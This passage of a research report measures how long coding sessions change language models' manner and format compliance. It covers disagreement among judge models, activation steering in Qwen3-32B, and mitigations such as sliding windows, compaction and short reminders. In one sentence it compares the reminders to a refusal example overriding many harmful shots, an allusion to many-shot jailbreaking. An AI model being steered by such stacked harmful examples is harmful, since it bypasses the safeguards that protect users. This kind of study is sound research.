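The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found an average difference of +0.165 for Sonnet 5. Averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, and the combined figure for two of them was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked than on the size of the change. In tests from September 2026, the main judge found a difference of +1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and +0.01 for GPT-6 Astra, so newer models are not uniformly more stable.

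The size of the difference also depends on the comparison. For Sonnet 5, it was +0.200 relative to meaningless text and +0.684 relative to an empty context. The meaningless text, which contained no coding, therefore differed from the empty context by nearly half a point. Some of that may be an effect of length, and some may come from having an earlier exchange in the context.

In one test that did not need a judge, the researchers asked for a single line containing a command, with no introduction or formatting. After the coding session, four Claude models complied 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often than after filler, and their answers were typically longer. With a stricter format, such as one exact piece of text, Sonnet 4.6 showed no such change. The effect appears mainly where an instruction leaves the model some freedom.

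Nearly all of this evidence concerns behaviour. In the one exception, researchers measured how far the coding session moved Qwen3-32B's activations along the Assistant Axis, then steered them back. The projection recovered, but the judge's scores fell slightly instead of improving. The change along the axis therefore does not seem to have made this model express preferences, at least at the single layer they steered, and the experiment did not identify which internal change did.

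### Trimming, summarising and reminding

If old mistakes cause new ones, removing them from the context should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns. Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate running total for longer with smaller windows. This task suits a sliding window especially well because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. A coding agent may need an error message or a decision from hours earlier, which the window could have dropped.

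Asking the model to check its earlier work was less successful. Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the context filled up sooner and accuracy dropped sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking their earlier work.

Compaction keeps more information than a sliding window, but it did not restore the assistant's manner in *ContextEcho*. Across 169 compactions, the average difference changed by only −0.03. A summary could still have a brief effect when it replaces the old text, because in the main session the researchers took the next measurement about 100 steps after each compaction. Since 25 steps were enough to change most of the Claude models at the start of the session, any reset could have worn off by then.

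A short reminder worked much better. The researchers inserted about 78 tokens of scripted exchange before the question. The text told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a one-line command. They compared it with other insertions in ten sessions, using Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated examples of short note headings | 1.90 |
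| Unrelated examples of unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Reminder and example command | 2.91 |
| Same instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

Even unrelated exchanges raised the score, perhaps because any short, tidy example makes the next answer more restrained. The larger improvement from the reminder is partly to be expected, because the reminder denies that the model has preferences and the judge gives high scores to answers that do the same. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had hardly changed, so it is better understood as a strong instruction than as a way of undoing the session's effects.

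Still, a few lines restored the model's usual manner even though the whole coding session remained in the context, much as one refusal example could override hundreds of harmful shots. In Sonnet 4.5, the effect of these lines lasted for at least 20 further exchanges, the longest interval tested. The effect of repeating the user's original goal faded, however, so a reminder has to address the behaviour in question.

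Trimming the context to avoid drift also removes useful information. In *ContextEcho*, Sonnet 4.6 had to make the next tool call in a recorded session, after either the real history or an equally long one from an unrelated task. When the work continued on the same task, the real history raised the accuracy of the tool call's details by 0.324 on average. When the task had just changed, the gain was only 0.024. The samples are small, with 7 and 10 comparisons. The real history may have helped because it contained file paths and error messages that the model needed for its next step.
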